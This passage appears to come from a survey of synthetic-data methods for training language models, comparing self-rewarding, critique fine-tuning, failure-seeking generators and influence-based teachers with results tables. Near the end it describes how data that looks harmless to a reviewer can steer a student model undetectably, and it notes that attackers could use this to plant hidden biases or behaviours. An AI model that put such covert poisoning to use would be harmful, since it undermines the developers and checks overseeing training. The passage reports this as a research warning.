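They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of scoring answers. A model had written the justifications and scores in the second set, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. Each round then went as follows:

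1. A separate chat model wrote new instructions by the Self-Instruct method, including the ROUGE-L filter.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each instruction.
3. The same model scored each answer from 0 to 5, after a short justification. The rubric adds a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The pipeline averaged three scorings.
4. The best and worst answers became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal.

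The model trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model at the start of the round, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

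where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ was 0.1. At the start the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the bracket is 5 and the loss falls to 0.47. The formula uses the order of the two scores but ignores the distance between them. A pair with scores of 4 and 3.7 counts as much as a pair with scores of 5 and 1, even though the first difference may be noise in the scoring.

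On AlpacaEval 2, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.9% of comparisons before the first round, 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. The agreement between its scores and human rankings of pairs of answers also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds. But the initial scoring examples had already raised this figure from 65.1% to 78.7%, so human rankings contributed more to the model's scoring than self-training did.

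The scores also depended heavily on the wording of the rubric. Before the model was trained on scoring examples, its scores agreed with human judgments on 65.1% of pairs with the additive rubric, but on only 26.6% with another five-point prompt that described the levels as multiple-choice options.

The gains on AlpacaEval 2 may partly reflect answer length. The average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds, LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, and the win rates are not corrected for length. Human judges also preferred the later versions in a blind comparison on 50 instructions, but the judges were the researchers themselves. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and the GSM8K score fell from 60.3 to 57.7. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. They also found that adding only high-scoring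 answers to the training data did not help, but training on preference pairs did. A model's scores may therefore be useful for comparing its answers even when they don't help select examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds of self-training and expected the gains to level off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, by Wu, Yuan and colleagues, reports that the gains level off quickly because the training concentrates on answers and neglects judgement, so it has the model judge its own judgements too. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the earlier methods do poorly in mathematics and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LLM judges can also favour models similar to themselves.

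A theoretical analysis, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), uses a simpler reward, the log-probability that the model gives to its own answer:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x).$$

Training on this reward makes likely answers even more likely. A score on a written rubric can be high for an answer the model would rarely produce, so guarantees for one signal do not automatically apply to the other.

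### CoT-Self-Instruct: reasoning as a way to plan instructions

Constitutional AI and self-rewarding apply critique to answers but generate most of their instructions in the usual way. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) had the teacher reason before writing the instruction.

To generate a question with a checkable answer, the teacher receives two seed questions and analyses their subject, complexity, purpose and strengths. It then plans a new question of similar difficulty, writes it, solves it step by step and states one final answer, such as a number or a choice from A to D. Solving a problem while constructing it can be easier than solving it afterwards. For example, the teacher can write a quadratic equation with whole-number solutions by choosing the solutions first and multiplying out the brackets.

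For open-ended requests, the teacher lists what two seeds have in common, uses the list to plan a new request, and writes that request without an answer. The seeds are divided into eight categories, and both come from the same category because combining, for example, a storytelling request with a programming task tends to produce an unnatural request.

Yu and colleagues then filtered the results. Their Answer-Consistency filter has a model attempt each finished question $K$ times without seeing how the teacher constructed it. With $a_1, \ldots, a_K$ for the new answers and $a^*$ for the answer the teacher stated, the pipeline keeps the question only if

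$$\text{majority}(a_1, \ldots, a_K) = a^*.$$

Suppose a question's stated answer is 12. Out of ten attempts, four give 12, three give 10 and three give other numbers. Answer-Consistency keeps the question because 12 is the most common answer. A self-consistency filter, which uses only the votes, as *DS²-Instruct* does, would drop it if the threshold were half the attempts. If eight of the ten attempts gave 10, the self-consistency filter would keep the question and Answer-Consistency would reject it.

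Both filters can lose sound questions that are merely hard for the model, and both miss errors that it repeats.

Open-ended requests have no single correct answer to compare, so Yu and colleagues used a filter called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP). A model writes $K$ answers to an instruction $x$, a reward model $R$ scores them, and the instruction receives the lowest of these scores:

$$s(x) = \min_{k} R(x, y_k).$$

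An instruction whose answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 therefore gets 0.2. The reasoning is presumably that a confusing instruction will draw at least one bad answer. But a clear, difficult instruction may also draw one, in which case RIP would favour tasks that the answering model already handles reliably.

A single score cut-off would also have changed the mix of topics, since answers on some topics score higher than answers on others. Yu and colleagues avoided this by generating 32 requests from each pair of seeds and keeping the one with the highest score.

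The students were trained with rewards instead of supervised fine-tuning. For checkable questions, the student Qwen3-4B-Base attempted each question 16 times and received a reward for matching the stated answer. For open-ended requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each, and a reward model chose a pair for DPO. The students never learned to imitate the teacher's reasoning, so the results reflect only the effects of planning and filtering.

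### Separating planning from filtering

The most striking result on checkable questions compares two training sets of 5,000 questions, both generated by Qwen3-4B, a further-trained version of the student. Across three mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the student averaged 36.1 before training, 42.7 after training on the Self-Instruct set, and 53.0 after training on the CoT-Self-Instruct set.

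Only part of this 10.3-point difference comes from planning the questions. In the Self-Instruct condition, the teacher wrote both the questions and the answers without reasoning. When Yu and colleagues let it reason about its answers but not its questions, the student scored 49.5. Better answers therefore account for about 6.8 points, and planning the questions for about 3.5.

Filtering with Answer-Consistency then raised the score from 53.0 to 57.2, although only 2,926 of the 5,000 questions passed. To compare the methods at equal size, Yu and colleagues also trained students on 893 questions from each, the number of seeds they had. The table combines these results with those for 5,000 open-ended requests, whose score is the average over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with two LLM judges. In the first column, the teacher reasoned about its answers in both the planned and unplanned conditions.

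| Training data | Reasoning tests, 893 questions | Open-ended tests, 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data (the seed questions; WildChat requests) | 43.8 | 46.8 |
| Self-Instruct | 49.1 | 47.4 |
| Self-Instruct, RIP filter | 52.2 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 50.9 | 53.9 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, RIP filter | about 53 | 54.7 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, Answer-Consistency filter | 54.2 | not applicable |

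On the reasoning tests, planning added 1.8 points and the Answer-Consistency filter added another 3.3. Filtering mattered more than planning here, and filtered Self-Instruct data did better than unfiltered data from the planning method. Each score is an average over 16 solutions per problem, which reduces sampling noise but does not show how much the result would vary if the student model were retrained.

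The opposite holds on the open-ended tests, where planning added 6.5 points and filtering added 0.8. Planned and filtered requests also led to better scores than human requests from WildChat, even after the same filter had raised the score for the human requests to 50.7.

The evidence that reasoning caused the gain is weaker for open-ended tests. When Yu and colleagues only told the teacher to write a chain of thought before the new request, the score was 46.6, slightly below Self-Instruct. The successful prompt required more structured planning, but it also asked for diverse and creative requests, whereas the Self-Instruct prompt just asked for a new task, so some of the improvement may come from these other instructions. The same reward model scored instructions for RIP and chose the students' preference pairs, so any bias it had would affect both steps.

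The gain on reasoning tests depended on a good source of answers. When Qwen3-4B-Base, the student before training, supplied the answers, the scores were 42.5 with planned questions and 42.2 with unplanned ones. A self-consistency filter raised the score with planned questions to 44.6, still far below the scores with answers from the stronger model.

### Critiques of seeds used for both planning and revision

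Mehri and colleagues used critiques to write both instructions and answers. They took their seeds from LIMA, a carefully selected dataset of 1,000 instruction examples, and used GPT-4o mini as the teacher. For each seed instruction, the teacher described what made it effective, which subjects it covered and which skills it required, then wrote new instructions from this description. It also assessed the seed's answer for accuracy, relevance and completeness. It then drafted an answer to each new instruction and revised it using the parts of this assessment that applied. The pipeline could reuse each assessment for many new examples, so it needed far fewer critiques than drafts.

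They used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples from each of three versions of the pipeline:

| Use of critique | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| To plan instructions only | 39.0 | 29.8 |
| To plan, and to revise each answer with a critique of that answer | 42.9 | 30.8 |
| To plan, and to revise each answer with the critique of the seed's answer | 44.0 | 35.9 |

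These datasets have the same size and the same teacher, so they give fairly good evidence that revision helped. The standard error on AlpacaEval 2 is about 1.7 points, so the difference between the two kinds of critique is too small to interpret on that test. The 5.1-point difference on Arena-Hard is more substantial. The benefit of planning is harder to judge because Mehri and colleagues compared it with training on the seeds alone, which gave 32.5 and 29.2, and that dataset was a tenth of the size and had answers from people.

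### Critique Fine-Tuning: critique as the text to learn

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained students to write critiques. The input is a question $x$ and an answer $y$ that may be wrong, and the target is a critique $c$. The loss is

$$\ell_\theta(x, y, c) = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y),$$

where ordinary supervised fine-tuning would use $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A wrong answer is therefore part of the situation to which the student responds, and the student does not learn to reproduce it.

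In one example, the question is how mitosis, a form of cell division, contributes to the continuity of life. The answer is mostly right but claims that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. The critique explains that another process, meiosis, produces them, accepts the rest and concludes that the answer is wrong.

The main dataset has 50,000 questions from WebInstruct, a collection from educational and quiz websites that is about two-thirds mathematics. Language models had extracted and refined its answers, and GPT-4o judged only about 56% of the sampled answers correct. GPT-4o then wrote critiques of the answers. Wang, Yue and Chen compared training on these critiques with training on three sets of 50,000 answers: the original answers, original answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, and new answers by GPT-4o. At test time, all the students answered questions without writing a critique. The table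 gives their average scores over six mathematics tests.

| Student | Before training | Original answers | Answers judged correct | GPT-4o's answers | GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques beat training on the best set of answers by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points for the three student models. Wang, Yue and Chen summarise these gains as 4 to 10 points. Training on the original answers made all three students worse, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 17 points. Faulty data still helped GPT-3 in Self-Instruct, but these later models could already solve many of the problems, so imitating mistakes could harm them more.

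The comparison with GPT-4o's answers is the most informative because the questions and the teacher are the same. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 55.2 when trained on critiques limited to about the length of the ordinary training data, against 50.4 when trained on GPT-4o's answers. Length therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, although critiques tend to be longer than answers and so contain more tokens to learn from.

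Wang, Yue and Chen varied other parts of the method with the same student:

- On two other mathematics datasets, MetaMathQA and NuminaMath, critiques raised the average from 37.5 to 53.3 and from 47.3 to 53.2 compared with training on the original answers.
- Critiques of the student's own answers gave 55.1, against 57.1 for critiques of the answers in WebInstruct.
- With GPT-4o mini as the critic, the score fell to 52.0.
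- Adding 50,000 ordinary question-answer pairs to the critiques lowered the score to 54.8. Training on the critiques first and the pairs afterwards gave 51.6.

The result with GPT-4o mini is well above the 40.4 for answers judged correct, the comparison that Wang, Yue and Chen emphasise. But it is only 1.6 points above the score for GPT-4o's own answers, so the quality of the critic accounts for much of the advantage. Training on GPT-4o mini's answers would have been a fairer comparison, but they do not report that result.

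The averages also need some caution. One of the six tests, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points to that test's score. Wang, Yue and Chen also used MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark, to select the best version of each student, and MATH is another of the six tests. On Minerva-Math, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 42.3 after training on critiques and 25.7 after training on GPT-4o's answers, a gap too large for either problem to explain.

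Training the student with this method takes about 8 GPU-hours, not counting the compute GPT-4o used to write 50,000 critiques. The trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.2 on five tests, close to the 50.9 of SimpleRL, a reinforcement-learning method that used 1,152 GPU-hours on the same base model.

Because GPT-4o wrote the critiques, these gains are evidence for learning from a stronger model's criticism but provide little evidence about self-critique. Wang, Yue and Chen inspected 50 of the critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20%, including one that approved faulty algebra in the solution of a quadratic equation. They also had the trained student criticise and redo its own solutions at test time. At the same sampling temperature, it scored 78.8 on MATH when it answered directly and 77.9 with the better of two self-critique procedures.

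## The case for letting the student's errors guide generation

A critic can check whether an example is correct and clear, but the text alone doesn't show whether the student already knows what the example teaches. The same Evol-Instruct data helped Mistral-7B but not Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers in the third group conclude that the only way to find out what the student lacks is to test it. They want to choose what the teacher writes next based on the student's mistakes or its measured gains from training.

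Mistakes are easier to measure than an example's effect on training, since the developer only has to grade the student's answers. But a mistake can mean that the student lacks a skill it could learn, or that the question is broken or far too hard. To find out whether an example helps, the developer has to train the student on it, at least briefly, and measure what changes.

### LLM2LLM: new examples from old mistakes

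Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2LLM*, consider a developer who has a small set of questions with known answers and wants a student to do well on that one task. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Train the student on the seed examples and everything the teacher has written so far.
2. Have the student answer the seed questions, and collect those it gets wrong even after training on them.
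3. Show each of these to the teacher and ask for one new example that tests the same idea in a different way.
4. Add the new examples to the data, and start the next round from the original pretrained student.

Lee and colleagues ran the method for ten rounds with Llama-2-7B as the student and GPT-3.5 as the teacher. The student scored 1.0% on GSM8K's test set after ordinary fine-tuning on 74 of its training problems, and 19.6% after training on those plus 391 generated problems. With all 7,473 training problems, adding generated problems raised the score from 36.0% to 41.2%. They acknowledge that the method suits small datasets best.

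The teacher never writes variants of its own examples. Some of its examples contained logical errors, which further rounds could have spread. The rule also limits the size of the dataset. If the student gets a share $p$ of the questions wrong in every round, $n$ seeds grow to $n(1+jp)$ examples after $j$ rounds. If the teacher also wrote variants of generated examples, the dataset would grow to $n(1+p)^j$. For 100 seeds, ten rounds and $p = 0.5$, the totals are 600 and 5,767 examples. When Lee and colleagues dropped the rule in a test with 100 GSM8K problems, the teacher wrote 4,302 new examples instead of 471, and the student's score fell from 23.7% to 18.3%.

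It is harder to tell whether concentrating on mistakes helps. AugGPT, an earlier method that rephrases every example whether or not the student can answer it, reached 18.1% from the same 100 problems. But AugGPT also uses a different prompt, so the 5.6-point difference may not come from the choice of questions.

A one-round version of LLM2LLM is more informative. The teacher wrote five variants of each mistake at once, 490 in total, which implies that the student had failed 98 of the 100 seeds. A student that fails nearly everything gives the teacher almost no guidance, and this version scored 16.3%. In the ten-round version, the student made about 47 mistakes per round, so later examples could concentrate on problems it still couldn't solve. That version scored 7.4 points higher, which is fair evidence for following the student's errors as they change.

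The generated problems even did better than 471 additional real ones, which gave 19.9%. But on TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, real examples did better, with 89.2% against 78.8% for LLM2LLM.

The choice of teacher still matters. From 74 seeds, the student reached 19.8% with GPT-4 Turbo as the teacher but only 11.8% with Llama-2-70B, whose examples were less varied. The method is also limited to finding mistakes on questions for which the developer already has answers.

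### ReverseGen: training a model to find failures

*Forewarned is Forearmed* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReverseGen, a method for searching for failures beyond the seed questions by training a separate model, the proposer, to write questions that the student answers badly.

The proposer first learns to imitate the seed questions and then writes many new ones. The pipeline removes near-duplicates, GPT-4o mini filters out invalid questions, and the student answers the rest. The DPO pairs use questions the student fails as the preferred examples and questions it handles well as the rejected ones. The proposer trains on these pairs and writes more questions, and the cycle repeats. In the mathematics and honesty experiments, GPT-4o mini wrote the answers for the student's final training.

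In one question from the mathematics experiment, a class has 25 students, of whom 14 have studied physics, 12 chemistry and 5 neither. How many have studied both? Twenty have studied at least one subject, so the answer is 14 + 12 − 20 = 6. The student model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, subtracted the 5 from 26 instead of from 25, got 21, and answered 4. This looks like a real weakness that more examples could correct.

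However, training on such questions made little difference. GSM-Plus is a version of GSM8K with problems altered to test how robust a model's reasoning is.

| Training questions | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 58.8 |
| Proposer without training on failures | 81.4 | 59.0 |
| Proposer with training on failures | 80.9 | 59.3 |

Teaching the proposer to seek failures lowered one score by 0.5 points and raised the other by 0.3. On GSM8K, 0.5 points is about seven of the 1,319 test problems. Li, Gao and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may not measure what the student learns from the difficult questions, or that such questions need a better training method. Either may be true, but these results don't show that seeking failures helped.

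The honesty experiment is more favourable. Its aim was to make the confidence of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, match its accuracy. A failure is a multiple-choice question on which ten sampled answers from the student disagree widely. In the training data, answers to such questions include the added words "I am unsure". The main measure is average precision, which is high if the student is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

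| Training questions | Number | Average precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, from the MMLU benchmark | 2,448 | 0.701 | 48.2% |
| Proposer without training on failures | 2,448 | 0.685 | 44.5% |
| Proposer without training on failures | 10,000 | 0.729 | 46.8% |
| Proposer with training on failures | 2,448 | 0.703 | 44.9% |
| Proposer with training on failures | 10,000 | 0.763 | 48.0% |

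At each of two dataset sizes, seeking out the student's failures raised average precision, by 0.018 and 0.034. Using about four times as many questions raised it more, by 0.044 and 0.060.

A proposer rewarded for the student's failures can also be rewarded for bad questions. One of the "uncertain" questions gives two cubic polynomials, $f$ and $g$, and asks for $f(g(x))$. The correct answer has degree nine, but every option is a cubic except "None". The student's answers may have varied as much because of the strange question as because of any gap in its knowledge, and the check by GPT-4o mini did not remove the question. Optimizing harder for failures would probably produce more such questions.

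### Montessori-Instruct: measuring the effect of one example

In *Montessori-Instruct*, Li, Yu and Xiong (2024) measured the student's improvement rather than its errors. They trained the student on a single example and checked whether it did better on other examples, then trained the teacher to write more examples of the kind that helped.

The measurement is data influence. Let $L(\theta)$ be the student's average loss on a reference set, and let $\theta'$ be its parameters after one training step on the example $(x, y)$. The influence of the example is

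$$I(x, y) = L(\theta) - L(\theta').$$

A positive value means that the step lowered the reference loss. The classical influence function is harder to compute because it measures how the loss of the fully trained model would change if one example had slightly more weight in training. Li, Yu and Xiong approximate it with a single step from the student's current state.

For plain gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$, the influence is approximately

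$$I(x, y) \approx \eta \, \nabla L(\theta) \cdot \nabla \ell_\theta(x, y),$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the loss on the example and each gradient gives the direction in which the parameters would have to move to increase that loss fastest. If the student has already mastered the example, the second gradient is close to zero and so is the influence. The influence is also near zero if the example teaches something unrelated to the reference set, since the two gradients are then roughly at right angles. A novelty or difficulty score can't detect either case.

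Suppose the reference loss is 1.500. It falls to 1.496 after one training step on example A, and rises to 1.503 after one step on example B from the same starting point. The influence of A is 1.500 − 1.496 = 0.004, and the influence of B is 1.500 − 1.503 = −0.003. An LLM judge gave A 3 points out of 5 and B 5 points, perhaps because B's answer is more thorough. A pipeline that selects by the judge's scores would generate more examples like B, while Montessori-Instruct would generate more like A.

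It does this by applying DPO to the teacher. The loss is the one Yuan and colleagues used for self-rewarding, again with $\beta = 0.1$, but the pair is now two instructions the teacher wrote from the same prompt of seed examples. The instruction with positive influence serves as the preferred answer, and the one with negative influence as the rejected answer. If training doubles the teacher's probability of writing A's instruction and halves its probability of writing B's, the bracket in the loss is 2 log 2 = 1.386, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626.

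As with the judge's scores in self-rewarding, the size of the difference is lost, so a pair with influences of 0.004 and −0.003 counts no more than a pair with 0.0001 and −0.0001.

### From influence scores to training data

The teacher was Llama3-8B-Instruct and the main student was Llama3-8B, the base model from which Meta had trained the teacher. A version of the Alpaca data with answers by GPT-4 provided the seeds and also served as the reference set. Influence in this experiment therefore measures whether the student gets better at predicting GPT-4's answers to Alpaca-style instructions.

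Li, Yu and Xiong first trained the student on 1,000 ordinary examples from the teacher. The teacher then wrote four instructions for each seed prompt and one answer for each instruction. About 10,000 examples remained after ROUGE-L filtering. They measured each example's influence on the student, formed 6,792 pairs and trained the teacher on them. The improved teacher then wrote 10,000 new examples for the student. In a second round, they repeated the measurements with the updated student.

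The pairs give some idea of what the teacher learned. An instruction to find the most efficient way to transport a package across a city, considering traffic, distance and cost, had positive influence. So did a request for a public service announcement about recycling. Explaining artificial intelligence in 100 words and translating a sentence about a hotel room had negative influence. After training, the teacher wrote longer instructions, with more writing tasks and fewer translations and calculations. Some of these changes resemble those that Evol-Instruct prompts for directly, so the influence results partly agree with the usual guess that harder instructions make better training data.

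### Results against other methods

The table gives the main results for Llama3-8B. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates against the student trained on Self-Instruct data, so that student's own figure is 50% by definition. MT-Bench tests conversation over several turns, and an LLM judge scores the answers out of 10. Self-Reward, LLM2LLM and Montessori-Instruct each ran for two rounds, and every method supplied 10,000 examples.

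| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.4 | 5.60 | 51.3 |
| Self-Instruct | 50.0 | 50.0 | 6.49 | 58.8 |
| Self-Instruct with GPT-4o as teacher | 55.0 | 56.4 | 5.92 | 50.4 |
| Self-Reward with GPT-4o as judge | 53.5 | 57.3 | 6.80 | 56.4 |
| LLM2LLM | 52.6 | 55.0 | 6.52 | 57.8 |
| Montessori-Instruct, first round | 54.9 | 58.6 | 6.90 | 58.8 |
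| Montessori-Instruct, second round | 56.8 | 60.2 | 7.09 | 60.1 |

Montessori-Instruct did best in all four columns after two rounds, but plain Self-Instruct data gave a slightly higher score on the science questions of GPQA (31.9 against 31.2).

Compared with data from the much weaker Llama teacher, GPT-4o's data gave the student a higher AlpacaEval win rate but lower MT-Bench and GSM8K scores. With GPT-4o's data, the student's GSM8K score fell slightly below its starting point. Li, Yu and Xiong conclude that a stronger model doesn't necessarily write better training data than a weaker one tailored to the student. But the Llama teacher beat GPT-4o on MT-Bench and GSM8K without any tailoring. Perhaps the student learned more easily from the Llama teacher's text because the two models share a base.

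The comparison also changes the rival methods. Llama3-8B was poor at scoring its own answers, so GPT-4o judged them for Self-Reward. LLM2LLM needs questions with clear right and wrong answers, so Li, Yu and Xiong counted the half of the seeds with the highest training loss as mistakes. These adaptations are reasonable, but the poorer results of this version of LLM2LLM are weak evidence about how the original performs on mathematics problems. When the student was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, Montessori-Instruct and GPT-4o's data led to about the same score on AlpacaEval.

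The abstract of *Montessori-Instruct* reports much larger relative gains over Self-Instruct, 18.35% on AlpacaEval and 46.24% on MT-Bench, and the ICLR 2025 version repeats them. But the MT-Bench score rose by 9% after two rounds, from 6.49 to 7.09. The larger figures seem to compare the two methods' first-round improvements over the untrained student. On MT-Bench, these were 1.306 points for Montessori-Instruct and 0.893 for Self-Instruct, a difference of about 46%. The same calculation with the uncorrected AlpacaEval rates gives about 18%.

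### How much of the gain came from influence

The best test of influence changed only the signal in the pipeline for choosing between instructions. It replaced influence with either a GPT-4o score, whose rubric included a point for moderate difficulty, or the student's own training loss on the example. The figures are for one round.

| Signal for training the teacher | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | MT-Bench |
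|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's score | 53.4 | 54.9 | 6.73 |
| Student's training loss | 52.3 | 55.0 | 6.66 |
| Influence | 54.9 | 58.6 | 6.90 |

Influence did best on all three measures, while GSM8K scores were nearly the same. But GPT-4o's score gave more than half of influence's improvement over Self-Instruct on each measure. The remaining 1.5-point gap in the first column is smaller than the standard error Mehri and colleagues reported on the same benchmark. The evidence modestly favours influence over a judge's score.

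The choice of seeds mattered at least as much. The length-corrected win rate was 52.3% with seeds from Open Assistant, a collection of human-written conversations, and 57.6% with seeds from AlpacaEval itself, so generation worked better when the developer already knew the test questions.

The win rate depended on how the pipeline used the influence scores. When Li, Yu and Xiong trained the teacher to write better instructions, the length-corrected win rate was 54.9%. It was 50.6% when they used the more influential half of the examples as new seeds without training the teacher, and 51.6% when they trained the teacher to write better answers to fixed instructions. They suggest that fixing the instruction leaves the teacher less room to improve.

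Influence also changes as the student learns. The share of upcoming examples with positive influence fell during training, so a single measurement becomes increasingly outdated. Repeated measurement takes time. The method added an average of 5.8 seconds per example for an 8B student, or about 16 hours for 10,000 examples without parallel processing.

A developer can save compute by measuring influence on a smaller student. Li, Yu and Xiong trained a teacher on TinyLlama's preferences and used its data to train four larger students from different families. All four did better than with Self-Instruct data. This transfer makes the smaller student useful, but it also suggests that part of what the teacher learned was how to write better instructions in general, rather than what TinyLlama in particular lacked.

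Li, Yu and Xiong tested datasets of 10,000 examples and left open whether the advantage lasts at around 100,000, the size they consider typical for production. Other researchers have since re-implemented the method.

### Dataset Policy Gradient: a reward for each example

A single training step is a crude approximation of a full training run, in which thousands of examples act together. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, April 2026) presents Dataset Policy Gradient, a method that calculates the effect of each example through several steps of training.

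Let $\theta_D$ again be the student after training on dataset $D$, and let $\Phi(\theta_D)$ measure how well it meets some goal. The aim is to train the teacher to maximise the expected value of $\Phi(\theta_D)$, which optimises training utility directly. Rewarding the teacher with the result of each full training run would take far too much compute, and a single result doesn't show which examples helped.

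Thrush and colleagues give every example $i$ a weight $w_i$ in the student's training loss. All weights are 1, so training proceeds as usual. They then calculate how $\Phi$ would respond to a tiny change in each weight:

$$r_i = \left.\frac{\partial \, \Phi(\theta_{D,w})}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w = 1}.$$

This derivative is the teacher's reward for example $i$. If raising an example's weight from 1 to 1.01 would raise $\Phi$ by 0.0002, the reward is 0.02. If it would lower $\Phi$ by 0.0001, the reward is −0.01. Reinforcement learning then makes the teacher more likely to write examples with high rewards. The calculation goes backwards through the student's training steps, so it accounts for the order of the examples and the details of the optimiser. With a single step of plain gradient descent, the derivative reduces to the product of gradients given above for influence.

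Thrush and colleagues chose strange goals to test how precisely they could control a student with generated text. The teacher, a Llama 3.2 model, paraphrased Wikipedia articles, and its prompts didn't mention the goals.

- After training on the paraphrases, a 21-by-21 block of weight changes in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, formed a QR code that a phone could scan.
- When the goal was a low loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian text, the teacher learned to write its paraphrases of English articles in the right language.
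- When the goal was a low loss on a particular 32-character identifier, the teacher eventually wrote out the identifier, which had appeared nowhere in its earlier text.

The language experiment also tested several proxy signals as alternatives. One rewarded the teacher using a language classifier, and another rewarded it for how similar its text was to the target text. None reliably taught the teacher to paraphrase in the right language. In the rare cases when it used the right language, it had collapsed into repeating a few words.

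The method's success depended on the optimiser and on how many training steps the calculation covered. It worked when the student trained with Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, and failed with plain gradient descent. In a smaller version of the QR experiment, with the number 67 as the image, only a calculation through 96 training steps produced a perfect result, and it took two attempts. For the languages and the identifier, one step with Adam was enough.

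Thrush and colleagues also prove that the per-example rewards approximate the ideal but unaffordable training signal. Under certain smoothness assumptions, the error is of order

$$\eta^{1/4} B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T},$$

where $\eta$ is the student's learning rate, $B$ the number of examples per step and $T$ the number of steps. The error is small for large batches and a learning rate that is small relative to the number of steps. But the proof assumes plain gradient descent, the version that failed in the experiments. Thrush and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for Adam.

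These experiments show most clearly that a student's measured response can steer a teacher towards almost any goal a developer can write as a differentiable function. They are weaker evidence about training assistants, because the students trained on paraphrased articles, not on instructions and answers, and no experiment tried to make a student more helpful or better at reasoning. An AlpacaEval win rate isn't differentiable, so a developer would have to use something like the loss on a reference set, which is another proxy. The QR code alone took about 20 million paraphrases, because each of the teacher's 200 updates used 98,304.

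The paraphrases that encoded the number 67 still looked like ordinary Wikipedia text. A person or an LLM judge checking them one by one would have had little chance of noticing their effect on the student. Thrush and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the same technique to plant biases or behaviours through harmless-looking data.

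## Do quality and difficulty scores predict what a student learns?

Developers use quality and difficulty scores to decide which model should write the data and which examples to keep. The scores are useful only if higher-scoring data improve the student more. The results for Self-Instruct, Alpaca and WizardLM can't show whether this happens, because the projects differed in the teacher, the student, the amount of data and the tests. Since late 2024, researchers have run larger comparisons that hold most of these factors fixed.

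### Comparing teachers under equal conditions

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, introduced AgoraBench, a benchmark that measures how well a language model generates training data for a student model. They gave six models the same prompts and seed data, and each model produced 10,000 examples in each of nine settings. The settings combine three subjects (mathematics, code and instruction following) with three tasks: writing new instructions and answers, answering a fixed set of instructions, and rewriting existing examples to improve them. The student was always Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the unfiltered data. Including follow-up experiments, the study used 1.26 million examples and trained 99 students.

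Their measure is called Performance Gap Recovered (PGR). It compares the student's improvement with that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version that Meta trained from the same base model on more than 10 million examples:

$$\text{PGR} = 100 \times \frac{S(\theta_D) - S(\theta_0)}{S(\theta_{\text{ref}}) - S(\theta_0)}.$$

The numerator is the training utility of the dataset $D$, and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is Meta's version. Suppose the base model scores 40 on a test, Meta's version 60 and the student 49. The student gained 9 points and Meta's version gained 20, so the PGR is 9/20, or 45%. A negative value means that training made the student worse than the base model. PGR also depends on how much Meta's training helped. If Meta's version had scored only 50, the same nine-point gain would have given a PGR of 90%.

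The table gives each teacher's own average score on the six tests, followed by the PGR of its students.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | New examples, average | New examples, code only | Answers only, average | Rewriting, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 46.8 | 73.6 | 35.2 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 24.1 | 23.4 | 28.8 | 17.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4 | 25.3 | 41.9 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
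| Llama-3.1-405B | 75.0 | 10.1 | 12.6 | 24.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.6 | 24.9 | 58.7 | 21.5 | −4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 22.8 | 55.7 | 19.4 | 5.6 |

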